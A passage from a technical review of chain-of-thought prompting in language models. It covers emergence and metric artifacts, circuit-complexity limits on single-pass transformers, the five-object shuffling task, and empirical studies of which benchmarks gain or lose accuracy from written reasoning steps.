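Wei and colleagues reported that intermediate steps begin to help at about 100 billion parameters. Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting as one example of emergence. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They count a prompting method as emergent if it is useless or harmful until the model is large enough.

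The 100 billion figure is approximate. PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its score on GSM8K and went from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. The emergence paper's table lists thresholds from 62 billion to 175 billion, depending on the model and the task. Some of the threshold's sharpness also comes from the choice of models. The GPT-3 series goes from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion with nothing in between, so a gradual improvement over that range would look sudden.

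The model size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help can also change. In the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues expected better data and training to lower it, and they noted that Nye and colleagues' scratchpad training had helped a 40-million-parameter model add eight-digit numbers. Models much smaller than those of 2022 now benefit from writing out their steps.

### Did the scoring create the jump?

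Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged the idea of sudden emergence altogether. They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case. Let a model's underlying skill z grow smoothly with its size s, and let the benchmark record a pass only when z exceeds some threshold τ:

$$z_s = a \log s + b, \qquad A_s = \mathbf{1}\{z_s > \tau\}$$

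The recorded score A stays at 0 until z crosses τ, then jumps to 1, although nothing sudden has happened to the model.

Problems that take several steps show a similar effect. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the final answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who marks only final answers will therefore see a steep curve, even though accuracy on each step rises in a straight line.

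When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they allowed that some jumps might be genuine.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument in the emergence paper. They conceded that marking only the final answer can disguise gradual progress, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appear in classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three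 began to improve at about the same point, when the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level.

Later reviews mostly take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave other discontinuities.

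This dispute has limited bearing on the question of latent capability. PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting and 56.9% with it. The model, problems and scoring method were the same, so the metric can't have created the gap, though it could have exaggerated it, since a modest improvement at each step produces a large one in the final answers.

The argument about scoring matters more for the flat curve of direct-answer scores. In both comparisons of 2022, direct answers counted only as right or wrong, so low scores don't prove that a model had no one-pass skill. A model whose skill was growing slowly would have scored much like a model with none. In the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' accuracy stayed near chance while the probability they gave to the correct answers was already rising.

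There is also reason to expect that some of the capability was absent. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many steps, each depending on the last, might need a network whose number of layers grows with the number of steps. If so, the flat curve for long enough problems reflects a limit of the network, and no direct prompt could have overcome it.

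## What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

A proof can sometimes show that no direct prompt will get a model to solve a problem, which testing can't do because there are too many prompts to try. GPT-3, PaLM and the other models in the 2022 comparisons are transformers, a type of network that performs a fixed number of operations in sequence for each token it produces. If a problem needs more sequential operations than that, rewording the question will not help.

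A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position information from the previous layer's output at earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. After the final layer, the list at the last position determines the scores for possible next tokens.

Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it is the same for every prompt. A longer prompt adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but no layers. When each result depends on the one before, the network has to compute them in successive layers, and a long enough chain will require more layers than the model has.

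Writing removes this limit. Each new token becomes part of the model's next input, so a result that took every layer to compute becomes the starting point for another full pass. A model with 50 layers that writes 200 tokens can carry out a calculation about 10,000 layers deep, although only one token carries over from each pass to the next. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

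### What fits into a single pass

Computer scientists study problems of this kind with circuits. A circuit is made of simple gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output.

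The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The definition of P is much less restrictive, since a program can use each result to compute the next for as many steps as its running time allows.

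Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer's single pass stays within TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that TC⁰ circuits can multiply two long numbers or add up a long list of them. So this theory gives no reason to think that multiplication, or the lists Robertson gave GPT-3 in 2020, were beyond a single pass in principle.

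### How much each written step adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it may write before it answers.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory |
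| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve while reading the input once, and some others |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Behind the last row is a pair of bounds. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer can solve with t written tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

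$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^2 + n^2)$$

A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. To prove the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that imitates the machine one step per token. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To look up the symbol at a given position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the most recent token that records a write there.

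This construction assumes a slightly unusual transformer. Attention must divide its weight equally among the positions it selects and ignore the rest, no position may attend to itself, and each layer must be able to normalize a chosen part of its input rather than all of it. The upper bound on the right-hand side doesn't need these assumptions, so Merrill and Sabharwal's results are firmer about what real transformers can't do than about what they can.

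The second row of the table may seem surprising. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name a concrete problem where a logarithmic number of written steps would help, and Li and colleagues' proofs suggest why. A chain of log₂ n yes-or-no tokens has only n possible versions, so a wide, shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the rest. The steps therefore let the network compute nothing it couldn't have computed in one pass.

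Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. Each token is the output of one gate. For example, a circuit might apply NOT to its first input, then use AND to combine the result with its second input. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate, then reads that 1 and the second input and writes 1 for the AND gate. The circuit's wiring is stored in the numbers that mark each position in the transformer's input.

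This covers everything in P and more, partly because the theorem allows a different network for every input length. In practice, a developer trains one network for all lengths, which is closer to what Merrill and Sabharwal assume. Li and colleagues' version is more realistic about precision, because it needs only a constant number of bits for each internal number, and real models run at a fixed precision such as 16 bits.

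At constant precision, a single pass falls into an even smaller class, AC⁰, which has no MAJORITY gates. These circuits can't decide parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s) once the string is long enough. But Li and colleagues report that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in practice, so a large model that fails on short strings probably hasn't learned a method its design allows.

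### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a problem that does seem to need written steps is keeping track of five objects as someone rearranges them. With steps on paper, it is easy:

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two objects | B A C D E |
| Move the first object to the end | A C D E B |
| Swap the third and fifth objects | A C B E D |
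| Move the third object to the front | B A C E D |

Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and one instruction, so a transformer that writes down the arrangement after every instruction does the same small computation at each step, however many instructions there are.

A network that must answer in one pass has to combine the instructions internally, and it can save time by combining them in pairs. The first two instructions together amount to "take the objects from places 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, in that order", and the last two to "take the objects from places 5, 1, 2, 4 and 3". The network can work out both rules at the same time, then merge them into a single rule that turns A B C D E into B A C E D. Each round halves the number of rules, so 4 instructions take 2 rounds, 1,000 take 10 and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the input, but the number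 of layers is fixed.

A transformer can solve some problems without working through the input one step at a time. It can add a list of numbers all at once because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when combining a series of shuffles, but mathematicians know how to break that problem into a fixed number of counting steps, however many shuffles there are, when there are at most four objects. No such method is known for five objects.

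A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 makes it unlikely that a shallow circuit can compose permutations of five objects. He proved that if one could, shallow circuits could solve every problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n, which is roughly the depth the pairing method uses. TC⁰ and NC¹ would then be the same class. Most researchers think they are different, but nobody has proved it.

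The claim that written steps are necessary here depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. If it is true, every transformer has some number of shuffles beyond which it can't always produce the right answer in one pass, whatever the prompt. The claim that written steps are sufficient needs no conjecture. Neither does the separation at constant precision, because mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is too weak for this problem.

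Two of the tasks on which Kojima and colleagues' trigger phrase worked well look similar but are in TC⁰. Shuffled Objects has only three objects, and following a coin through a series of flips amounts to computing parity. Something other than a limit on what one pass can compute must therefore explain the gains on these tasks.

### What trained networks do with the shuffles

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without written steps, the networks were right about 20% of the time at most lengths and depths, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With steps, they did well even with few layers. Written steps also provide more information during training, so Li and colleagues trained another set of networks that had to predict the intermediate arrangements but couldn't feed them back in. These did worse than the networks with a chain of thought, especially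 with few layers.

The theorems so far concern perfect performance, so a network that fails on one input in a billion hasn't solved the problem, whereas benchmarks measure average accuracy. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore studied the best average score that any shallow circuit can reach, which they call the task's ceiling. When the task is to compose a sequence drawn from the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, the ceiling approaches 1 in 60, the rate of guessing, as the sequence gets longer. For networks whose precision grows with the input, this result must also depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since an unconditional proof would settle that conjecture.

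The small networks tested by He and colleagues behaved much as the theory predicts. Those that wrote the running result after every permutation scored 100% on sequences of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, the score fell to about 1 in 60. Networks trained to answer without a chain could keep track of about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Filler gives the network more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add depth, which supports counting success with filler as a one-pass skill.

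He and colleagues also described the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With four permutations, it was right 62% of the time with its chain of thought and at most 3% of the time without. Their theorem can't explain this drop, though they present it as the one the theorem predicts. A four-layer network handled about 30 permutations in one pass, and Qwen3-32B did just as badly without a chain on two easier versions of the task that shallow circuits can solve. More likely, Qwen3-32B had not been trained to solve this kind of problem without written steps, or it couldn't process the long table of rules in the prompt quickly enough.

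### Arithmetic and tables of partial answers

Feng and colleagues proved similar results for problems closer to school mathematics. One is to evaluate an expression containing brackets and the four basic operations. To keep every number within a single token, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, a chain of thought could run

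$$3 \times (4 + 5) - 6 \;\to\; 3 \times 2 - 6 \;\to\; 6 - 6 \;\to\; 0$$

Each step does one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Feng and colleagues showed that a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can write such solutions for expressions of any length. Four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem at every length without written steps, unless its width grows faster than any power of the input length.

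Feng and colleagues then turned to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into smaller ones, solves them in order and stores the answers for reuse. A familiar example is finding the fewest letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. The program fills in a table with the number of edits needed for ever longer beginnings of the two words, and each entry depends on at most three earlier ones. The researchers proved that a transformer of constant size can fill in such tables step by step, provided that the table isn't too large, each entry depends on a fixed number of others and the rule for combining them is simple enough for a small network.

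In that proof, the transformer feeds each table entry back to itself as a list of numbers rather than as ordinary tokens, so the steps are "written" only in a loose sense. The proof also doesn't show that every dynamic programming problem needs steps. Feng and colleagues proved that steps are necessary in one case, deciding whether a string obeys the rules of a certain grammar, and again only if the conjecture holds.

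In their experiments, three-layer transformers trained on a million worked solutions were almost perfect on all four tasks tested, including systems of five equations with solutions about 500 tokens long. Transformers with up to five layers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. A transformer trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18, which suggests that it learned something like a general procedure.

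### Two explanations for shorter problems

A GSM8K problem takes only a few steps, and modern networks have dozens of layers. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and don't specify how long an input must be before their results apply, so they can't show that a five-step word problem needs a chain of thought. Two arguments from probability also apply to short problems.

Gwern's explanation is the simpler one, and it uses the same formula as the argument about scoring: a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ if the model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the answer. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on a five-step task from 59% to 95%. He suggests that a chain of thought raises p by replacing one hard problem with several easier ones, and that even a small rise compounds over the steps. He guesses that matching that improvement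 with direct prompts might take a model more than ten times as large. The formula also suggests that small models gain so little because they make too many mistakes at each step.

The formula doesn't explain why writing should raise p, and it leaves out the possibility that a model will notice a mistake and correct it. It also implies that long chains often fail, since even at 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. The transformers in the proofs can use chains of any length because they never make a mistake.

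Qwen3-32B's scores on the shuffling task give a rough test of whether p is constant. A success rate of 62% on four permutations implies that p is about 0.89, which predicts 38% on eight permutations and 24% on twelve. The actual scores were 29% on eight and no more than 7.5% on twelve. The model's steps evidently became less reliable as the problem got longer, so assuming a constant p is too optimistic here.

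Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, offer a reason why several small steps should be easier than one large one. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of Paris. A model trained on such text learns the two separate facts well but learns the direct connection poorly. If it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can answer using the two facts it knows.

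In terms of probability, a model that wants to predict C from A can go through an intermediate fact B:

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through intermediate facts helps in a simplified case. The facts form a line, and an idealized model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. The model is also biased towards treating all values as equally likely. For two facts that never appear together in training, its direct estimate reflects only this bias, so with two possible values it is always 50%. Estimating through the intermediate facts always gives a result closer to the truth. Suppose that each fact agrees with its neighbour 90% of the time, but the bias lowers the model's estimate of this to 70%. The ends of a line of three facts then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The model's estimate through the middle fact is 58% (0.7²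 + 0.3²), which is too low but closer than 50%.

They then trained small language models on samples from artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables, never including certain strongly related pairs in the same sample. When each sample covered a neighbourhood of closely linked variables, a model that generated intermediate variables predicted these separated pairs much better than one that answered directly. When each sample covered almost the whole world, the intermediate variables made little difference. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help either, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra tokens. Direct answers were almost perfect for closely related pairs that appeared together in the neighbourhood samples.

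These worlds are much simpler than human text, and Prystawski and colleagues had to choose strong links for the effect to show. They say the explanation fits the trigger phrase better than prompts with worked examples, because with the trigger phrase the model has to come up with the intermediate steps itself.

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error for prompts that do contain worked examples into two parts. Prompting error comes from having to infer the intended task from the examples, and it falls exponentially as the number of examples increases. Pretraining error comes from what the model failed to learn during training, and more examples don't reduce it. The analysis treats the model as approximately Bayesian, meaning that it favors tasks that better account for the examples. If that is roughly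 right, examples mainly show the model which task to do. This fits PaLM's results on GSM8K, where voting closed most of the gap between scores with and without examples.

### Where the ability lies

If the conjecture is true, a transformer has no hidden ability to work out a long enough series of five-object shuffles in one pass, so "Let's think step by step" can't uncover one. The network can do the task only together with the text it writes, which is the written-step reading of latent capability.

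Unlike the shuffles, the France example takes only two lookups, which don't need many layers, and a model trained on many texts that mention France together with an oceanic climate could answer directly. Prystawski and colleagues' models lacked a one-pass skill because of their training data, so different data could have supplied it. An experimenter who sees only that direct prompts fail and a chain of thought succeeds can't tell this case from the shuffles.

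If no transformer of a given design can do a task in one pass, training cannot change that. But a proof that written steps make the task possible shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their results don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively, and Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt triggers the steps.

A network can learn much less than it could represent. On one of He and colleagues' easier versions of the shuffling task, a shallow circuit can get every answer right, but the small networks they trained to answer without written steps scored 25% on sequences of length 128. Written steps seem easier to learn, at least with good training. In Feng and colleagues' arithmetic task, accuracy stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training solutions contained a missing step and a wrong token. But those networks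 were trained on a million solutions to one task, all in a fixed format. GPT-3 and PaLM had to learn their methods from whatever worked steps people happened to have written down, and no theorem about circuits shows which methods they learned.

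## Which tasks gain from written steps

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues guessed that a chain of thought helps most when the problem is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and making the model larger has done little to improve its direct answers. But as the method spread, many people came to expect it to help with any question that calls for reasoning.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed published results to see which tasks gain from a chain of thought. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, accuracy averaged 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

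A problem is "symbolic" in this sense if people agree on a formal system for solving it, as they do for 12 × 4. No such system exists for deciding where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. Several tasks that seemed to be exceptions turned out to have a symbolic part, such as a navigation task that comes down to counting steps.

Researchers may publish a method's successes more often than its failures, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, which has harder mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting made little or no difference on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt hardly changed which tasks benefited.

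Outside mathematics and formal logic, written steps still produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Scores on StrategyQA improved for 10 of the 14 models, although Kojima and colleagues' gain on it had disappeared once they used a better answer phrase for the direct prompt.

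On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. A model writes an equals sign when it has found something to calculate, so this grouping depends partly on what the model did. The result therefore shows that written steps help when there is a calculation to write down, but it is less useful for predicting from the question alone whether they will help.

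### Setting up a problem and working it out

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event but overstates the actual number by 20%. Solving it takes a plan (1.2 × n = 48) and then arithmetic (n = 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40). Sprague and colleagues wanted to know which part a chain of thought improves. They had models write the plan as a short computer program, or as formal statements for logic problems, and then finish by answering immediately, working through the plan step by step, or passing it to software that could run it.

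Models did much better when they worked through a plan than when they wrote one and answered immediately, especially on mathematics, and planning alone didn't produce most of the gain. Using a symbolic solver to carry out the plan worked best in most cases. The models could often set up a problem that they could not finish in one go, as the written-step reading predicts. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver.

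### Does the gain grow with the number of steps?

If the limit on sequential operations in a single pass matters in practice, direct answers should get worse as problems need more steps, while answers after a chain of thought should hold up. Kurtulush (2026) tested this on three instruction-tuned models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. He registered his hypotheses before collecting most of the data, including the riskier claim that a chain would be useless or harmful on questions that need little sequential work.

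The theorem that inspired these hypotheses applies only to prompts of more than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens for these models, far longer than any real prompt, so Kurtulush uses it as motivation rather than to make exact predictions. To stop the model from writing out its working in direct answers, he limited them to 32 tokens on three of the benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, which asks for a short Python function. With a chain of thought, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for direct answers and then with a chain of thought.

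| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Mean change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 | +60.6 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 | +60.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 | +1.2 |

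The gains in mathematics don't seem to depend on memorized problems. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test after changing the names and numbers in the problems, and the gains were still between 60 and 65 points.

The larger Qwen model's GSM8K scores also fit the prediction about depth. Its direct score fell from 54% on problems that need one calculation to 18% on those that need four to six, while its score with a chain stayed above 90%. But the chain also raised the score on one-calculation problems by 44 points, although a single calculation shouldn't need a chain and PaLM gained nothing on SingleOp in 2022. There were only 48 one-calculation problems, and counting calculations may miss some reasoning that isn't arithmetic. A model trained heavily on writing out solutions may also perform unusually badly when the prompt forbids it. If so, part of the 60-point gain reflects a one-pass skill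 that the direct prompt suppressed.

Kurtulush's riskier prediction was that direct answers would do at least as well as a chain of thought on MMLU, but all three models did slightly better with the chain. He suggests that very high direct scores on ARC-Challenge, perhaps because the questions were in the training data, left little room for an effect. That could explain why there was no gain, but a model that scores 95% has plenty of room to get worse. The simpler conclusion is that the extra text did no harm on these questions.

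The 28.7-point loss on HumanEval is the only large one, and the answer format may well have caused it. The scoring program runs the longest code block in the response. A model that explains itself first might write an outline, a function and some tests in separate blocks, and the longest may not be the solution. The smaller Qwen model also beat the larger one when answering directly, which is odd for models from the same family. Kurtulush calls the loss genuine but unexplained, and adds that 256 tokens is enough to write a whole function, so this benchmark compares coding immediately with explaining first.

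Format errors had already misled Kurtulush twice. An early draft reported that chain of thought sharply lowered scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but the scoring program was taking the first capital letter in each response, which was A whenever the chain began by listing the options. A later draft gave the larger Qwen model a direct-answer score of 15.9% on HumanEval instead of 62.2%, because stray formatting tokens made working programs crash. The final paper's breakdown of HumanEval by depth still averages 15.9% for direct answers, so it appears to use the uncorrected scores and shouldn't count as evidence. Kurtulush has released the raw outputs, so someone could settle the question about the 7B model by reading the programs that failed.

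### When written steps make answers worse

Better evidence of harm comes from other kinds of task. *BrainBench* (2026) finds that extended thinking hurts on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first intuition is sometimes correct and further reasoning can lead the model to abandon it. This resembles the CommonsenseQA failures of 2022, where the model began with the right answer and reasoned its way to another. *BrainBench* also finds that extended thinking helps with questions about what a speaker really means, because the model can reconsider a literal reading.

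*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looks at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer, probably in part because harder questions produce longer reasoning. The length itself also seems to do some damage, since limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification, and they did better when they had to reason first and then match the result to an option.

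According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), studies consistently find that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Written steps can therefore raise or lower accuracy compared with no steps, depending on how much the model writes.

Steps can also interfere with quick judgements. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human participants. After the trigger phrase, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it after the score. When a firmer instruction made it reason first, its ratings still matched people's less closely than when it answered directly. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports that chain-of-thought prompting did not improve performance overall on abstract puzzles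 and lowered every tested model's score on one multiple-choice set.

Some symbolic tasks, such as those that involve individual letters, don't seem to gain from written steps. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares the same models with their thinking mode on and off. Qwen3.6-27B did worse at recognizing palindromes with thinking on, while for Gemma4-31B the setting made almost no difference on four letter tasks that it could already do nearly perfectly. A capable model apparently doesn't need to write out the work for these tasks, even though they have formal rules.

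On tasks where written steps lower a model's score, an evaluator who used only step-by-step prompts would underrate the model, just as evaluators who asked only for direct answers underrated GPT-3 at arithmetic.

### Stacking blocks

A chain of thought may help only with problems that closely resemble ones the model has seen. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem where the model must rearrange blocks into a given order. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The researchers showed models how to build stacks of two or three blocks, then asked for stacks of three to twenty. The table shows the percentage of the 261 problems solved.

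| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Trigger phrase | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples that explain why each move is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples of a method for this version only | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

The trigger phrase had almost no effect on this task. Examples of a suitable method helped, but accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks got taller, even though the same method works at any height. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns rather than learn a procedure from the prompt. They also say that no other prompt comes close to the 59.3% GPT-4 reached with the most specific one. That is too strong, because GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the general method, and Claude did better with the general method than with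 the specific one.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) offers a different explanation for planning failures: a chain of thought runs in one direction, whereas many planning problems require exploring several options and going back after a mistake. Its example is the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Models imitated the style of the worked examples without reaching a solution. This explanation fits the Game of 24, but it can't account for Stechly and colleagues' main result, because stacking blocks from a table requires no exploring.

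Their other experiments better support the idea of a latent skill. They gave GPT-4-Turbo longer versions of the 2022 tasks. The trigger phrase raised its score from 10% to 53% on last letters and from 24% to 56% on arithmetic expressions, slightly more than worked examples did. On coin flips, a prompt from the 2022 study kept accuracy above 90% for up to 30 steps. The direct score on the arithmetic task also depended heavily on wording. It rose from 24% to 46% when the prompt mentioned that every intermediate result was a single digit, though part of that rise may come from better guesses.

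Accuracy on last letters and arithmetic still collapsed as the problems got longer. Stechly and colleagues reject the obvious explanation, that mistakes accumulated, because five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, answered all 118 possible single-digit sums correctly. They infer that the models had failed to learn the method. That doesn't quite follow, because in a long expression the model must also find the right pair of brackets and copy everything else accurately, and testing the sums alone measures neither skill.

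### Models trained on two operations

Outsiders don't know exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial data made with two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

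On familiar combinations, the models got the whole chain right 100% of the time. The researchers then trained models on every combination except one, which moved the first letter to the end twice. On that combination, the models wrote correct reasoning but almost never the correct answer, and they got the whole chain right 0.01% of the time. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

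Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a bound on a model's average loss on test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R̂ is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. It limits how badly a model can do, so it can't show that a model must fail on unfamiliar problems. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B and the bound rules out nothing. The bound also applies to any model, whether or not it writes steps, so the argument depends on the experiments.

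A model trained on only two operations has had little chance to learn that operations can combine freely. A large language model is trained on text describing a wide variety of procedures, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture that variety. They did find similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same data, though fine-tuning on such a narrow task may itself make a model rigid.

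The failures were also easy to repair. Making the missing kind of problem about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, or 150 examples in a million, was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the models depend on familiar patterns. It could equally point to a skill that light training can bring out, since learning two new operations from scratch would presumably take more data.

These two studies cast doubt on whether a few worked examples can teach a model a procedure that it will follow at any length. The models in Kurtulush's test kept nearly all their gains on new names and numbers, so the studies don't show that a chain of thought brings out only near-copies of old solutions. As with the 2022 results, a method that a model learned from its training text can still be a latent capability.

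### Long problems with little variety

*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses statements in propositional logic to separate two ways in which problems can be unfamiliar, a task's depth (how many steps a problem takes) and its breadth (how many different problems the task contains). The researchers trained some models to write a reasoning trace before answering and others to answer directly, then tested how well each kind handled longer problems. Models with traces did better on broad, shallow tasks, while those that answered directly did better on narrow, deep ones.

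In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute blog post, William Tong and Ege Çakar report that answering directly beats using reasoning traces by up to 50 points on deep tasks. They theorize that traces help a model generalize across varied problems, but that a long trace dilutes the information needed for the answer.

This need not contradict Kurtulush's finding that deeper problems gain more from a chain. He tested finished models on varied word problems, most of which take fewer than seven steps, whereas these models had to go beyond the lengths they had trained on. In a task with little variety, a network may also find a shortcut to the answer without following every step. The models learned from fixed traces, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models that develop their own traces through reinforcement learning.

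### Why the instruction now matters less

By 2025, adding "Think step by step" to a prompt helped much less than it had in 2022. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested the instruction on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, 25 times with an instruction to think step by step, and 25 times with neither.

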